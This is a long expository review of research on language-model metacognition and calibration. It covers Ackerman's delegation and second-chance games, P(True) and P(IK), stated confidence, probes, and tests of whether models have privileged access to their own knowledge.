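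Nearly all the models delegated more often when their teammate was better, but some hardly delegated at all, even to a teammate that had answered everything correctly. The OpenAI models were almost always biased toward answering rather than delegating, and GPT-5 was the most biased. Ackerman suggests that this bias comes from training and could explain GPT-5's poor score.

Reluctance to delegate can greatly lower the correlation between a model's choices and its results. Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right and knows exactly which ones. If it delegates the other 40, the correlation is 1. If it delegates only five of those 40, the correlation falls to 0.28, even though it knows just as much. A maximum correlation of 0.3 therefore doesn't show how much the models knew about themselves unless we also know how often they delegated.

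Grok 3 had the opposite bias. Although its teammate had answered only five of 50 questions correctly, Grok delegated a question about a sports team "as a test" of whether the teammate might know. It also said what its own answer would have been, and this matched its baseline answer. Ackerman found that such answers often matched the baseline on SimpleQA. Grok's choice to delegate therefore did not show that it lacked an answer.

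Claude Opus 4.1 kept reasonably good track of the teammate's score but invented scores for itself. One explanation put its own score on the practice questions at 22 percent, and others put it at 64 percent. Ackerman takes these contradictions as a sign that no real internal signal was guiding the model. The explanations may also be inaccurate about how the model made its choices.

A model that must reply with either an answer or a letter for "teammate" may delegate just because no single answer is more probable than that letter, as in Hampton's third explanation. To test for this, Ackerman had several models first reply only with whether they would answer. If a model chose to answer, it then received the question again and answered it. The models' choices still generally followed their baseline entropy, but less closely, so competition between responses may account for part of the original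 result.

Few models made good use of the teammate. A team should be able to beat both its members if each question goes to whichever one is more likely to get it right. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, achieved this, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. In the large majority of cases, the team did substantially worse than its better member would have done alone.

### Short answers and multiple choice

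Ackerman's interim report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, explains that the game needed four sets of questions because the results from the original two could be explained in two ways. Eight of 11 models were significantly more accurate on the GPQA questions they chose to answer than on the whole set, but only two models were on SimpleQA. Either the models were better at judging their reasoning than their knowledge of facts, or they needed to see the answer among the options.

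Results from the new versions suggested that improvement depended on whether the questions came with answer options. Several models that had failed to improve on short-answer factual questions improved when the same questions were multiple-choice, and rewriting the reasoning questions as short-answer ones substantially reduced the improvement. One possible interpretation is that models can judge what they recognize but not what they can recall.

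The item-by-item results don't support that conclusion. Most of the models showed a significant correlation between their choices and their baseline results on all four sets, though the highest was only 0.32. Five of the 11 still did after controls for visible features. In the later paper, the difference between formats was not statistically significant either (p = 0.08), although there could still be a modest one. So models seem to have some information about whether they can recall an answer, even without seeing options.

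The gain in accuracy differed between formats partly because it also depends on how often a model delegates. In the invented example above, the reluctant model would raise its accuracy only from 60 to 63 percent. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o delegated too rarely, while Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet delegated too often.

Models also lost accuracy by changing answers between the baseline test and the game. A guess on a four-option question has about a 25 percent chance of being right, but a guess at an obscure name or date will almost always be wrong. Changing answers especially hurt DeepSeek's model, which switched too many from right to wrong.

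Ackerman expected factual questions to be easier to judge, since people often seem to know at a glance whether they know a fact, but the models judged them no better. No one has yet given people the same test, so the difference between people and models is only a conjecture.

These results don't measure a feeling of knowing, because the models had not first failed to recall the answer. In the multiple-choice versions, they also saw the options when they chose whether to answer. An experimenter could combine the two designs by taking questions whose answers a model can't recall and showing them without options. As in Hampton's experiment, the model would choose before the test appeared, either taking a multiple-choice test itself or leaving it to a teammate.

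### The Second Chance Game

While the Delegate Game tests whether a model has information about how likely it is to be right, Ackerman's other game tests whether it can anticipate which answer it would give. The model receives a question from the baseline test, a message that its answer was incorrect (whether or not that is true), and an instruction to choose a different one. It doesn't see its original answer, so to do this reliably it has to work out what it would have answered and avoid it.

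Some answers change just because the prompt is different. As a control, Ackerman used a neutral prompt, which stated that the response had been lost and asked the model to choose again. If g is the share of answers that change in the game and n is the share that change with the neutral prompt, the score is

lift = (g − n) / (1 − n)

For example, if a model changed 40 percent of its answers in the game and 10 percent with the neutral prompt, its lift would be 0.3/0.9, or about 33 percent. A model that always changed its answer in the game would have a lift of 100 percent.

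Many models had a lift above zero, and newer and larger ones tended to do better, but even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Ackerman then checked three ways a model could raise its score without anticipating its own answer:

- If it chose at random, it would do no better than chance on the questions it had originally got wrong.
- If it picked options it considered implausible, it wouldn't favor the option it had ranked second in the baseline test.
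- If it made its choices noisier, its probabilities would be more spread out than before.

Ackerman applied these checks to 12 models on the multiple-choice sets. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results that none of the three strategies could explain on either set. In the interim report, when GPT-4.1 changed its answer, it chose its original second choice 57 percent of the time on GPQA and 71 percent on SimpleMC, compared with 33 percent expected from picking at random among the three other options. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 don't provide token probabilities, so Ackerman could not run all the checks on them.

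A fourth possible explanation is that a model told its answer was wrong concludes that the question is a trick and avoids the answer that *anyone* would be likely to give. That answer would often be its own first choice, and the next most plausible option would often be its second. The neutral prompt doesn't test for this, because it gives no hint that the obvious answer is wrong. A better control would tell the model that someone else's answer was wrong. If the model changed its choice just as often, its success would not depend on anticipating its own answer.

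The pattern of changes also gives some reason to doubt that the models can anticipate their answers. A model with this ability should most easily avoid its original answer when it was sure of that answer, because an unsure model might not know which option to avoid and would sometimes repeat its choice by accident. In Ackerman's paper, the models instead changed their answers more often when they had been uncertain. (The interim report gives the opposite direction, but its conclusion fits only the direction in the paper.) Ackerman infers that if the models do simulate their own answers, they do so differently from people.

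Success in one game did not imply success in the other. OpenAI's models gave the clearest results in the Second Chance Game despite their reluctance to delegate. Grok 3 often named its baseline answer correctly while delegating SimpleQA questions, but it failed to use this information in the Second Chance Game, where it did not change its answers to those questions more often when told they were wrong.

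### Are choices better evidence than reports?

Ackerman asked models how confident they were of getting each question right and compared this stated confidence with their choices in the Delegate Game. Stated confidence was more closely related than choices to visible signs of difficulty and, in most cases, less closely related to the models' baseline entropy. This supports using choices rather than stated confidence, at least for the models that provide token probabilities.

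Including a teammate also seems to improve the test. In a simpler "Pass Game", models gained a point for a correct answer, lost one for a wrong answer and could pass instead of answering. The results were broadly similar, but the models' estimates of how many educated people would know the answer were more closely related to passing than to delegating. Having a particular teammate to compare themselves with may make models less inclined to act as if they find hard what a typical person would.

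Ackerman concludes that recent models have at least a rudimentary ability to detect and act on their own confidence, but that this ability is limited and depends heavily on context. Ackerman acknowledges that the controls may have missed some visible signs of difficulty, and that developers may have trained some models to know which kinds of questions they are bad at.

Ackerman left out short-answer questions that a model declined to answer in the baseline test, which could have hidden some self-knowledge. The models generally said they declined because they didn't know the answer, and Ackerman does not count this as evidence of introspection. But these may be the questions on which a model has the best information about what it doesn't know. Excluding them could lower the correlation, much as excluding successful recall does in studies of the feeling of knowing.

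The larger difficulty is that a model's choice depends on more than how well it judges its own knowledge. To get the most questions right, a model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than its teammate. A bad choice could come from misjudging itself or the teammate, from treating a wrong answer as worse than a missed opportunity, or from a trained habit of always trying to help. The Pass Game has no teammate, but caution and habit can still affect the result.

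An experimenter could separate a model's information about what it knows from its willingness to delegate by repeating the same questions with teammates who are right 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of the time. Each decision to answer would count as "I know" and be scored against the model's baseline result on that question, giving one hit rate and one false-alarm rate per teammate. The AUROC calculated from the four points would measure sensitivity, whatever the model's general preference for answering or delegating. This wouldn't work for a model that keeps every question regardless of the teammate, but the experimenter could use the probability of delegating instead, if the model provides it.

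## How calibration and self-evaluation studies compare

Most research on whether language models know what they know comes from machine learning. It aims to attach a confidence level to every answer so that people can decide which answers to trust. The table compares its main methods with the recall, judge, recognize design, and the text below the table explains the measures P(True) and P(IK).

| Method | When the judgment comes | Items it covers | What scores it | Nearest metamemory judgment |
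|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | After the answer, often in the same reply | Every question answered | Whether that answer is correct | Retrospective confidence |
| P(True) | After the model sees a proposed answer | Every proposed answer | Whether the proposed answer is correct | Retrospective confidence |
| P(IK) and similar predictions | After the question, before any answer | Every question | How often the model answers correctly | Answerability judgment |
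| Agreement among samples | After several answers to one question | Every question | Whether the chosen answer is correct | None, since the researcher computes it |
| Probes | At whichever token the researcher reads | Every question | Whether the answer is correct | Answerability judgment or retrospective confidence |
| Abstention | In place of an answer | Every question that offers a way out | Accuracy on the questions answered, or on forced answers | Declining a test |
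| Recall, judge, recognize | After recall fails | Only unrecalled questions | A separate recognition test | Feeling of knowing |

### P(True) and P(IK)

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced both measures. The team worked at Anthropic and used models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, nearly all of them without the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

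"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" measured P(True) by sampling an answer from a model, showing the model the question again with that "proposed answer", and asking whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "(A)". Without examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed close to 50 percent for most answers. Adding examples improved its calibration much more than its AUROC.

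Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also improved its judgments, clearly for short answers and less for programs and written-out mathematics. Part of the gain may come from counting, because an answer that appears three times in five is more likely to be right.

P(True) is the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is true. It is a form of retrospective confidence when the model wrote the answer. A model usually has no explicit way to tell its own text from someone else's, as Kadavath and colleagues point out, so the same question also works for an answer the model didn't write. In that case it is a yes-or-no recognition test. Gekhman and colleagues used it this way, and a feeling-of-knowing experiment could use it as the criterion test.

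P(IK) stands for the probability that "I know" the answer. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each training question, so a question the model answered correctly 20 times had a target of two-thirds. They then added a single-number output to the model and fine-tuned the whole model to predict the target from the question alone. Estimating P(IK) this way requires training, unlike P(True).

The table shows results for the largest model, trained either on trivia alone or on the first four tasks listed. Lower Brier scores are better, and always predicting 50 percent would score 0.25.

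| Task | AUROC, trivia training | AUROC, four-task training | Brier, trivia training | Brier, four-task training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Completing a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| Mathematics word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

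After training on trivia alone, the model tended to give higher probabilities to arithmetic problems it would get right than to those it would get wrong, but these probabilities were poorly calibrated. On passage completion, it gave low probabilities to nearly everything. Sensitivity carried over to new tasks better than calibration, though neither carried over reliably.

P(IK) also changed with the text in the context window. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the 52-billion-parameter model gave itself an 18 percent chance of answering correctly. The figure rose to 78 percent when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. Correct hints raised P(IK) on mathematics problems, and incorrect hints raised it too, but by less. P(IK) therefore reflects information in the context as well as parametric memory.

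A high P(IK) doesn't always indicate knowledge, because a model can sometimes guess correctly. For example, a model that picked numbers at random would be right about three times in four when asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100.

Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) reflects only how hard a question is in general by comparing two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same design but different pretraining text. A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on questions that only A answered correctly and 0.408 on questions that only B answered correctly. B's average was 0.477 on the questions only B answered correctly and 0.409 on those only A did. Each model's predictions therefore carried some information specific to that model, but the difference was only about six percentage points.

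### Confidence stated after an answer

Chatbots tend to state high confidence whether or not they are right. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* tested models including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B on 2,487 questions from a US medical examination. Typical stated confidence ranged from 90 to 100 percent. Token probabilities were also high, but they exceeded 80 percent significantly more often for correct answers than for wrong ones.

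A statistically significant difference in confidence between correct and wrong answers can still be of little use for telling them apart. In *Performance of the Large Language Models*, a study of the Chinese nursing examination, GPT-4o rated its confidence at 8 or above for 165 of its 166 correct answers and for 67 of its 71 wrong ones. If a rating of 8 or above counts as "I know", the AUROC is about 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Gemini 2.0 Pro and DeepSeek V3 did no better by the same calculation. Newer models have replaced all three, so the figures describe systems of 2024 and early 2025.

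*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) asked models only for their confidence on each question, then asked for the answers separately. This significantly reduced overconfidence on two sets of exam questions and made confidence follow difficulty more closely. In metamemory terms, this replaces retrospective confidence with an answerability judgment, so the two confidence prompts measure different things.

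### Before and after a task, in people and models

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, collected judgments from people and commercial chatbots before and after a task. Two of their five studies concerned future events (football games and the Oscars), so no one had the answers in memory. In the other three, subjects guessed what sketches depicted, answered two-option trivia questions, or answered two-option questions about a university whose data were not online.

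In these three studies, subjects first did a few practice items with feedback and predicted how many of the remaining items they would get right. They then rated their confidence in each answer, and afterward estimated how many they had got right. The table shows averages for the sketches (out of 20) and the trivia (out of 22). The AUROC is based on confidence in individual answers, and was calculated for each person or conversation and then averaged.

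| Task and subject | Correct | Predicted before | Estimated after | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches: people | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 | 0.83 |
| Sketches: ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 0.77 |
| Sketches: Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 0.83 |
| Trivia: people | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 | 0.55 |
| Trivia: GPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 | 0.60 |
| Trivia: Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 | 0.62 |
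| Trivia: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 0.66 |
| Trivia: Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 | 0.57 |

Gemini's results on the sketches show how far calibration and sensitivity can come apart. It recognized fewer than one sketch in 20 and believed it had recognized 14, yet its confidence tended to be higher for its few correct guesses. (The 0.83 leaves out 11 of 30 conversations in which it got nothing right. With all its guesses pooled, the AUROC was 0.74.)

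Cash and colleagues conclude that people learn from doing a task and that models largely do not. On the sketches, people's estimates missed their true scores by an average of 2.95 items beforehand and 2.36 afterward, while ChatGPT's average miss grew from 1.47 to 3.67. The contrast is weaker across all three studies. Models' estimates became less accurate in six of ten comparisons, became more accurate in three and were no different in one. People's estimates clearly improved only on the sketches. Claude 3.5 Haiku's estimates improved in both studies that included it.

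The predictions made beforehand are also a limited test of self-knowledge. Each is a single number for a whole round, so it can be well or badly calibrated but can't show which questions the subject expects to miss. Overconfidence on one test also isn't good evidence of a stable trait, because a subject whose confidence only partly follows difficulty will overestimate itself on hard tests and underestimate itself on easy ones. On the trivia questions, the least accurate model overestimated itself the most, and the most accurate one underestimated itself.

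Each model answered only 22 trivia questions, repeated across 100 separate conversations. Cash and colleagues acknowledge that these conversations are not independent the way different people are. A few unusual questions could therefore account for much of the difference between two models' AUROCs.

### Agreement among samples

Another way to estimate confidence is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. If a model answers "Helsinki" seven times in ten and "Turku" three times, its agreement is 70 percent. Semantic entropy refines this by grouping answers by meaning, so that "Helsinki" and "It's Helsinki" count as the same answer, and measuring how widely the answers spread over the groups.

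Steyvers and Peters compare agreement among a model's samples to Koriat's 2012 theory that people feel certain when the candidate answers that come to mind agree. But Koriat's theory concerns a person's own feeling of certainty, while a researcher measures the agreement among samples from outside the model. A model could give highly informative samples and still be unable to report anything about them.

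Agreement among sampled answers can be measured without an answer key, but it is easy to confuse with the share of answers that are correct, which requires one. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) samples 20 answers to each question and uses the share that are correct as an estimate of P(IK). This share measures what the model knows, so one could score the model's judgment of its own knowledge against it.

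Agreement between samples fails when a model keeps making the same mistake. Training can also weaken it. Fu and colleagues found that after ordinary fine-tuning on facts, sample agreement, semantic entropy, token probabilities and stated confidence had AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.57 on new questions.

### What probes read

A probe's place in the text determines which judgment it resembles. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* reads internal activity at the last token of the prompt, the last token of the answer, and the next token. A probe at the end of the prompt has access only to the question, so it resembles an answerability judgment. A probe just after the answer is closer to a retrospective confidence judgment.

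Probes given only the question should be checked for reliance on clues in its wording. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) distinguishes detecting whether a model's answer is correct from detecting whether the question has an answer. On SelfAware, a collection of answerable and unanswerable questions, probes told the two kinds apart with AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99, but a simple classifier that used only the words in each question reached 0.87.

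The same study asked models directly whether they could answer correctly, as an untrained version of P(IK). The AUROC was 0.88 for Gemma 2 2B, 0.81 for Llama 3.1 8B and between 0.61 and 0.66 for the Qwen models. Gemma's score is only 0.01 higher than the 0.87 achievable from the wording alone. Direct questions also worked much less well on naturally occurring false premises, so success on SelfAware is weak evidence that models notice bad questions in ordinary use.

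A probe can also be accurate but add nothing to other available signals. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested models that pass their activity through the same layers repeatedly. One probe, which read the activity before the answer appeared, added nothing measurable to a baseline that included the length and token probabilities of the finished answers, features of the question, and agreement with three other samples. The probe is unnecessary if a user can wait for several answers, but it could give an earlier warning.

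### Ten models trained to predict their own accuracy

*LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) is the most informative recent study of what such training teaches. It used ten open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families, most with 3 to 9 billion weights. The oldest was Llama 2, and Qwen3.5-9B was among the newest.

The models answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, without reasoning first. There were five datasets: four-option and ten-option versions of the academic and arithmetic questions, and a four-option version of the medical ones. The researchers set aside whole topics for testing, so that models trained on pharmacology and surgery, for example, were tested on ophthalmology.

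They measured two properties of each model's response to a question. *Accuracy* was the probability it gave to the correct option. *Output consistency* was how strongly it favored any one option:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the options, and M is the number of options. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability.

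Suppose a model assigns 97 percent probability to one of four options and 1 percent to each of the others. Its consistency is about 0.88, whichever option is correct. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the 97 percent option is correct and 0.01 if it is not. Consistency therefore predicts accuracy well for a model that is usually right when it is confident, but fails on confident errors.

Before training, the researchers asked each model to estimate its percentage chance of being right. These estimates had almost no correlation with accuracy on the test topics (0.04 on average). They then fine-tuned a copy of each model, together with a probe on its final layer, to predict the original model's accuracy. The average correlation rose to 0.73, and every model improved on every dataset.

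Yax and colleagues acknowledge that the two figures are not a clean before-and-after comparison, because one comes from confidence the model stated in words and the other from a probe. The prompts also omitted the usual chat format for chatbot models, which may have made their stated confidence worse than in normal use. The fine-tuned copies could no longer answer questions, so in each pair, one version answered and another judged.

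On medical questions, the trained probe's confidence for Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with output consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Confidence was high on many questions for which the model consistently chose a wrong option. It also never fell below the chance level of 25 percent, although the model's accuracy on many questions did. A probe that relies on consistency cannot predict accuracy below chance.

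Arithmetic gave the opposite result, with the same model's confidence correlating more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). But the arithmetic test was much closer to the training material. It used multiplication by a one-digit number, and the training questions included harder multiplications as well as addition and subtraction with one-digit numbers.

Yax and colleagues tested every trained model on all five datasets to separate the effect of the subject from the effect of similarity to the training questions. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence followed accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on medicine and academic subjects. When models were trained on medicine or academic subjects, their confidence followed consistency on all five datasets, including arithmetic. Across the 38,581 test questions, confidence also followed accuracy less and consistency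 more as the questions became less similar to those in training.

The way the probes changed during training fits the same account. They first learned to track consistency. On medicine and academic subjects, they later learned how accurate the model was on particular training questions, but this did not carry over to the test topics.

Yax and colleagues repeated the experiment with probes halfway through the network to test whether the original probes had simply picked up the answer probabilities, which the model computes from its final layer. The midway probes still tracked consistency but mostly no longer tracked accuracy. Some information about how consistent the answers will be is therefore available well before the output.

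Yax and colleagues call following consistency a "first-person" form of metacognition, because it uses the model's own state. They call following accuracy "third-person", because an outsider could learn it by watching which questions the model gets right. They suggest that a model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, leaving no internal sign of the error. Their results support this for small models that answer without reasoning, but it is less clear for models that can reason about an answer and find a contradiction.

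The problem resembles the one Koriat found with misleading questions, where students felt sure because a wrong answer came readily to mind. But the models in this study saw all the options before making their judgments, so they could settle on one while reading and judge how strongly they favored it. They were judging a recognition test they could already see. To test whether a model can predict recall or later recognition, the experimenter has to ask for the judgment before showing the options.

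### Scoring abstention

Models that can decline to answer are usually scored by their accuracy on the questions they do answer. This accuracy is meaningless without the coverage, the share of questions answered, because a model can raise its accuracy by answering only the easiest questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* therefore compares methods at equal coverage. Among the 70 percent of answers ranked highest by a probe applied to the reasoning up to the final answer line, 92.6 percent were correct, compared with 88.4 percent when answers were ranked by surface features alone. At 95 percent coverage, the difference was within the noise.

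Accuracy on the answered questions still doesn't show whether the model was right to decline the others. One prompt in *I-CALM* (2026) addresses this by telling the model to say "I don't know" if it truly doesn't know, and then to give its best guess anyway. The guess serves the same purpose as the forced trials in Hampton's experiment with monkeys. If the guesses are often right, the model declined too readily.

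A model forced to guess in the same reply where it wrote "I don't know" could give a deliberately weak answer. Ackerman avoided this problem by asking for the guess in a new conversation.

### Where metamemory designs help, and where calibration does

Calibration studies mix questions a model can answer with questions it can't, so a model can score well without distinguishing among its failures. If its judgment is 0.9 for every question it answers correctly and 0.1 for every other question, its AUROC is a perfect 1. But if it later recognizes the correct answers to half the questions it missed, its judgments don't predict which half. Only a test restricted to the questions it missed would reveal this.

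Calibration studies also lack a separate criterion test, so they can't show whether an answer is stored in the model or missing. This matters in practice because more reasoning might recover a stored answer, but a missing one has to come from outside the model.

Metamemory researchers also choose or alter questions to find out what a judgment depends on. Yax and colleagues came close to this by comparing two signals over existing questions. A more direct test, modeled on Koriat's, would use questions that the model answers with equally high consistency, half of them correctly and half incorrectly. If a probe's AUROC on that set fell to about 0.5, the probe would have no information beyond consistency, which a high overall correlation could not show.

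Calibration research is larger in scale. Koriat's study of misleading questions had 36 students and 95 questions, while Yax and colleagues trained each of their ten models five times on each dataset. Large samples matter most for strong models, which make few errors.

Calibrated judgments also give people probabilities they can act on. Suppose that looking up an answer costs one cent and a wrong answer costs ten. The system should look up any answer with more than a 10 percent chance of being wrong. Gamma and d′ measure how well a model's judgments rank its answers, but they don't locate the 10 percent point in that ranking, which requires calibrated judgments.

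Calibration methods extend to open-ended work more easily than recognition tests do. Kadavath and colleagues used P(True) on whole programs, which could be checked by running them. A recognition test for the same task would need several plausible programs, only one of which worked, and a model could pick the right one by checking the code line by line, without remembering anything.

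## Self-knowledge or knowledge of which questions are hard

A model can predict many of its errors without consulting its own memory. Most models know the capital of France and few know where a minor medieval bishop was born, and anyone could guess this from the questions alone. A model that replies "I know" to questions like the first and "I don't know" to questions like the second will score well on gamma, d′ and AUROC. These scores do not show whether the model has privileged access, which is information about its own state that an observer with the same outside evidence lacks. To find out, an experimenter has to compare the model's predictions with such an observer's.

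### Feelings of knowing against plain difficulty

Nelson and colleagues made this comparison with people in 1986. They had 168 students try to answer general-knowledge questions and rank the ones they missed by feeling of knowing (FOK). Each student then took one of four criterion tests on the missed questions: recognition with four options, recognition with eight, relearning the answers, or reading the answers as they flashed on a screen. The researchers tried to predict each student's results in three ways.

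| Ranking of the missed questions | Mean gamma with the student's results |
|---|---|
| Share of people in published norms who recalled the answer | 0.38 |
| The student's own FOK | 0.28 |
| Average FOK of other people who missed the question | 0.12 |

Students' own feelings of knowing predicted their results better than other people's did, so those feelings contained some personal information. For example, a student who had taken a geography course could take that into account when judging a question about Delaware. But question difficulty predicted the results better still, and its advantage over students' own feelings of knowing was statistically significant on both recognition tests, though not on the other two tests.

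Inconsistent judgments don't explain this. When students compared the same two questions again, they made the same choice 83 percent of the time, and nearly all the inconsistency came from questions they had ranked close together. Difficulty was still the better predictor even for questions far apart in a student's ranking. Nelson and colleagues remark that a medium could seem to read minds just by knowing how well people in general do.

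The result reversed among questions of similar difficulty, where gamma was 0.34 for students' own feeling-of-knowing (FOK) judgments and 0.08 for normative difficulty. The students therefore had information that the norms lacked, although they would have predicted better overall by using the norms instead of their feelings. Privileged access requires only that a person's judgments add information to the outside evidence, even if they predict less accurately than that evidence does.

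Some of what a person knows about their own memory is also visible to others. Jameson, Nelson and colleagues (1993), in *The Feeling of Another Person's Knowing*, compared 106 people's predictions with those of observers who had watched them try to recall the answers, and with those of judges who knew almost nothing about them. The people themselves predicted best, then the observers, then the judges. Observers could see whether someone had given a wrong answer or none, how plausible the wrong answer was, and how long the person took to give up. Comparing someone's predictions only with those of an outsider who sees just the questions is therefore too weak a test of self-knowledge.

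### The same control for two models

To test a model, A, the experimenter needs a second model, B, to act as the observer:

1. Ask A several thousand questions and mark its answers.
2. Give A and B the same part of this record, either by fine-tuning both on it or by putting the same examples in both context windows.
3. Show both models new questions, without A's answers, and have each predict whether A will answer correctly.
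4. Compare the AUROCs of the two sets of predictions.
5. Repeat the test with B as the target and A as the observer.

Step 5 is needed because one model may simply be better at prediction. Suppose the AUROCs are as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Predictor | Predicting A | Predicting B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.76 | 0.78 |

B predicts A's results better than A does, which looks like evidence against privileged access. But B is the better predictor of both models, and its lead is much smaller when A is the target. Averaging over both models removes the effect of strength:

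self-advantage = (0.74 + 0.78)/2 − (0.76 + 0.70)/2 = 0.03

Huff and Ulakci's comparison of people and models had no such reversal, because the models predicted people's memory but nobody predicted the models'.

This correction assumes that a stronger model is better at predicting both targets by the same amount. It also doesn't account for knowledge that A and B share. If they belong to the same family, or if B learned from A's outputs, they will have stored many of the same facts. B can then predict A well from the facts it has stored, which hides any advantage A has in predicting itself. Shared training data has the same effect on unrelated models, since most of them learn from Wikipedia.

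Choosing a very different model as the observer can give A a false advantage. If B knows little about football, it can't tell a famous player from an obscure one, and A will predict better just because it understands the questions. A's developer may also have trained it to decline the kinds of questions it used to get wrong, so that A learned from a record of its performance that B never saw.

Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models that differed only in their pretraining text. Each gave a slightly higher probability that it knew the answer when only it could answer correctly. But each had trained only on its own results, so it could have learned what kinds of questions it tends to get right without drawing on its memory.

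Their second experiment removed this difference by training both models on both records:

| Predictor | AUROC predicting A | AUROC predicting B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.863 | 0.846 |
| B | 0.863 | 0.872 |

Of models A and B, only B had an advantage in predicting itself. The average self-advantage was 0.013, and Kadavath and colleagues describe the results as mixed but encouraging.

### Little advantage on exam questions

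Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran the test on larger models from 2024. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B on about 10,000 records of each other's answers and of their own, then tested them on about 3,500 new questions. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. The predictor received only the question in one version, and both the question and the target's full answer in the other.

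In their main example, Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6 percent accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2 percent. Neither figure means much alone, and the AUROCs are more informative, because Llama answered about 78.3 percent of the questions correctly and a predictor could have matched both accuracies by always replying "yes".

| Predictor | Target | AUROC, question only | AUROC, question and answer |
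|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |

With only the question visible, the average self-advantage was 0.013. The same calculation gives 0.009 for Qwen2.5-7B paired with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.005 when it is paired with Qwen3-8B. With this many questions, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.01, so the results rule out a large advantage but can't distinguish a very small one from none.

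The predictor's capability mattered far more when it was shown the answer. Qwen judged Llama's answers much better than Llama did, probably because Qwen could work out the right answer and compare, while Llama was likely to accept its own mistakes. Gemma 3 4B judged its own answers with 68.7 percent accuracy, while the larger Gemma 3 27B judged the 4B model's answers with 83.1 percent accuracy. Tests of retrospective confidence are therefore poorly suited to detecting privileged access, because a more knowledgeable observer has such a large advantage.

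Xiao and colleagues also trained a single copy of Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models. Its AUROC averaged 0.041 higher than that of separate copies each trained on one model's records. When the predictor was given the question and the chosen option, hiding the name of the model that chose it lowered the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. Most of what the predictor learned therefore applied to models in general.

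### When agreement hides the advantage

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that this kind of test can miss privileged access. In their data, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of mathematics problems. When models overlap this much, information about B's memory predicts A's answers nearly as well as information about A's memory does. Equal scores could therefore mean that neither model has privileged information, or that both do.

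The researchers used three 2024 models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, rather than asking the models for predictions. Each probe's input was activity at the end of the question, either from that model or from another. They trained each probe on all kinds of questions but also scored it separately on those that one model got right and the other got wrong.

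Probes that read the target's own activity had no consistent advantage on the full set of questions. On the questions where the models disagreed, these probes did better for all three models on all three factual datasets. They had no advantage on either mathematics dataset.

The factual advantage is small. Ashuach and colleagues report that it closes about 5 percent of the remaining gap to a perfect AUROC. In a further analysis that added the newer Qwen3-32B, the gains for the original three models were between 0.015 and 0.034 when averaged over layers, and seven of the nine gains were statistically significant. The published figures imply that probes reading the target's own activity had AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions, or about 0.53 to 0.59 at the best layer.

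Selecting questions on which the models disagree also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. If B's activity shows that B knows the answer, the probe will tend to predict that A knows it too, but on these questions A is wrong whenever B is right. A's probe could therefore score higher even if A's activity contained nothing special. The result is still evidence that at least one of the two models has information about its own memory, but the gap between the probes does not measure how much A has.

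Familiarity with the subject seems to account for much of what the probes detect. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, probes on the factual datasets kept 54 to 75 percent of their above-chance performance. The advantage from a model's own activity was near zero in the early layers and appeared about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network. That timing would fit a signal from retrieving the fact.

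They suggest that mathematics shows no advantage because a problem's difficulty lies in its structure, which any model can detect. Answer length could also explain the result. Factual answers could have at most 32 tokens, while the mathematics answers included up to 2,048 tokens of working. The probes read activity from before the working began, when there may have been little information about its outcome. Repeating the test with mathematics problems that the models answer without any working would help separate the two explanations.

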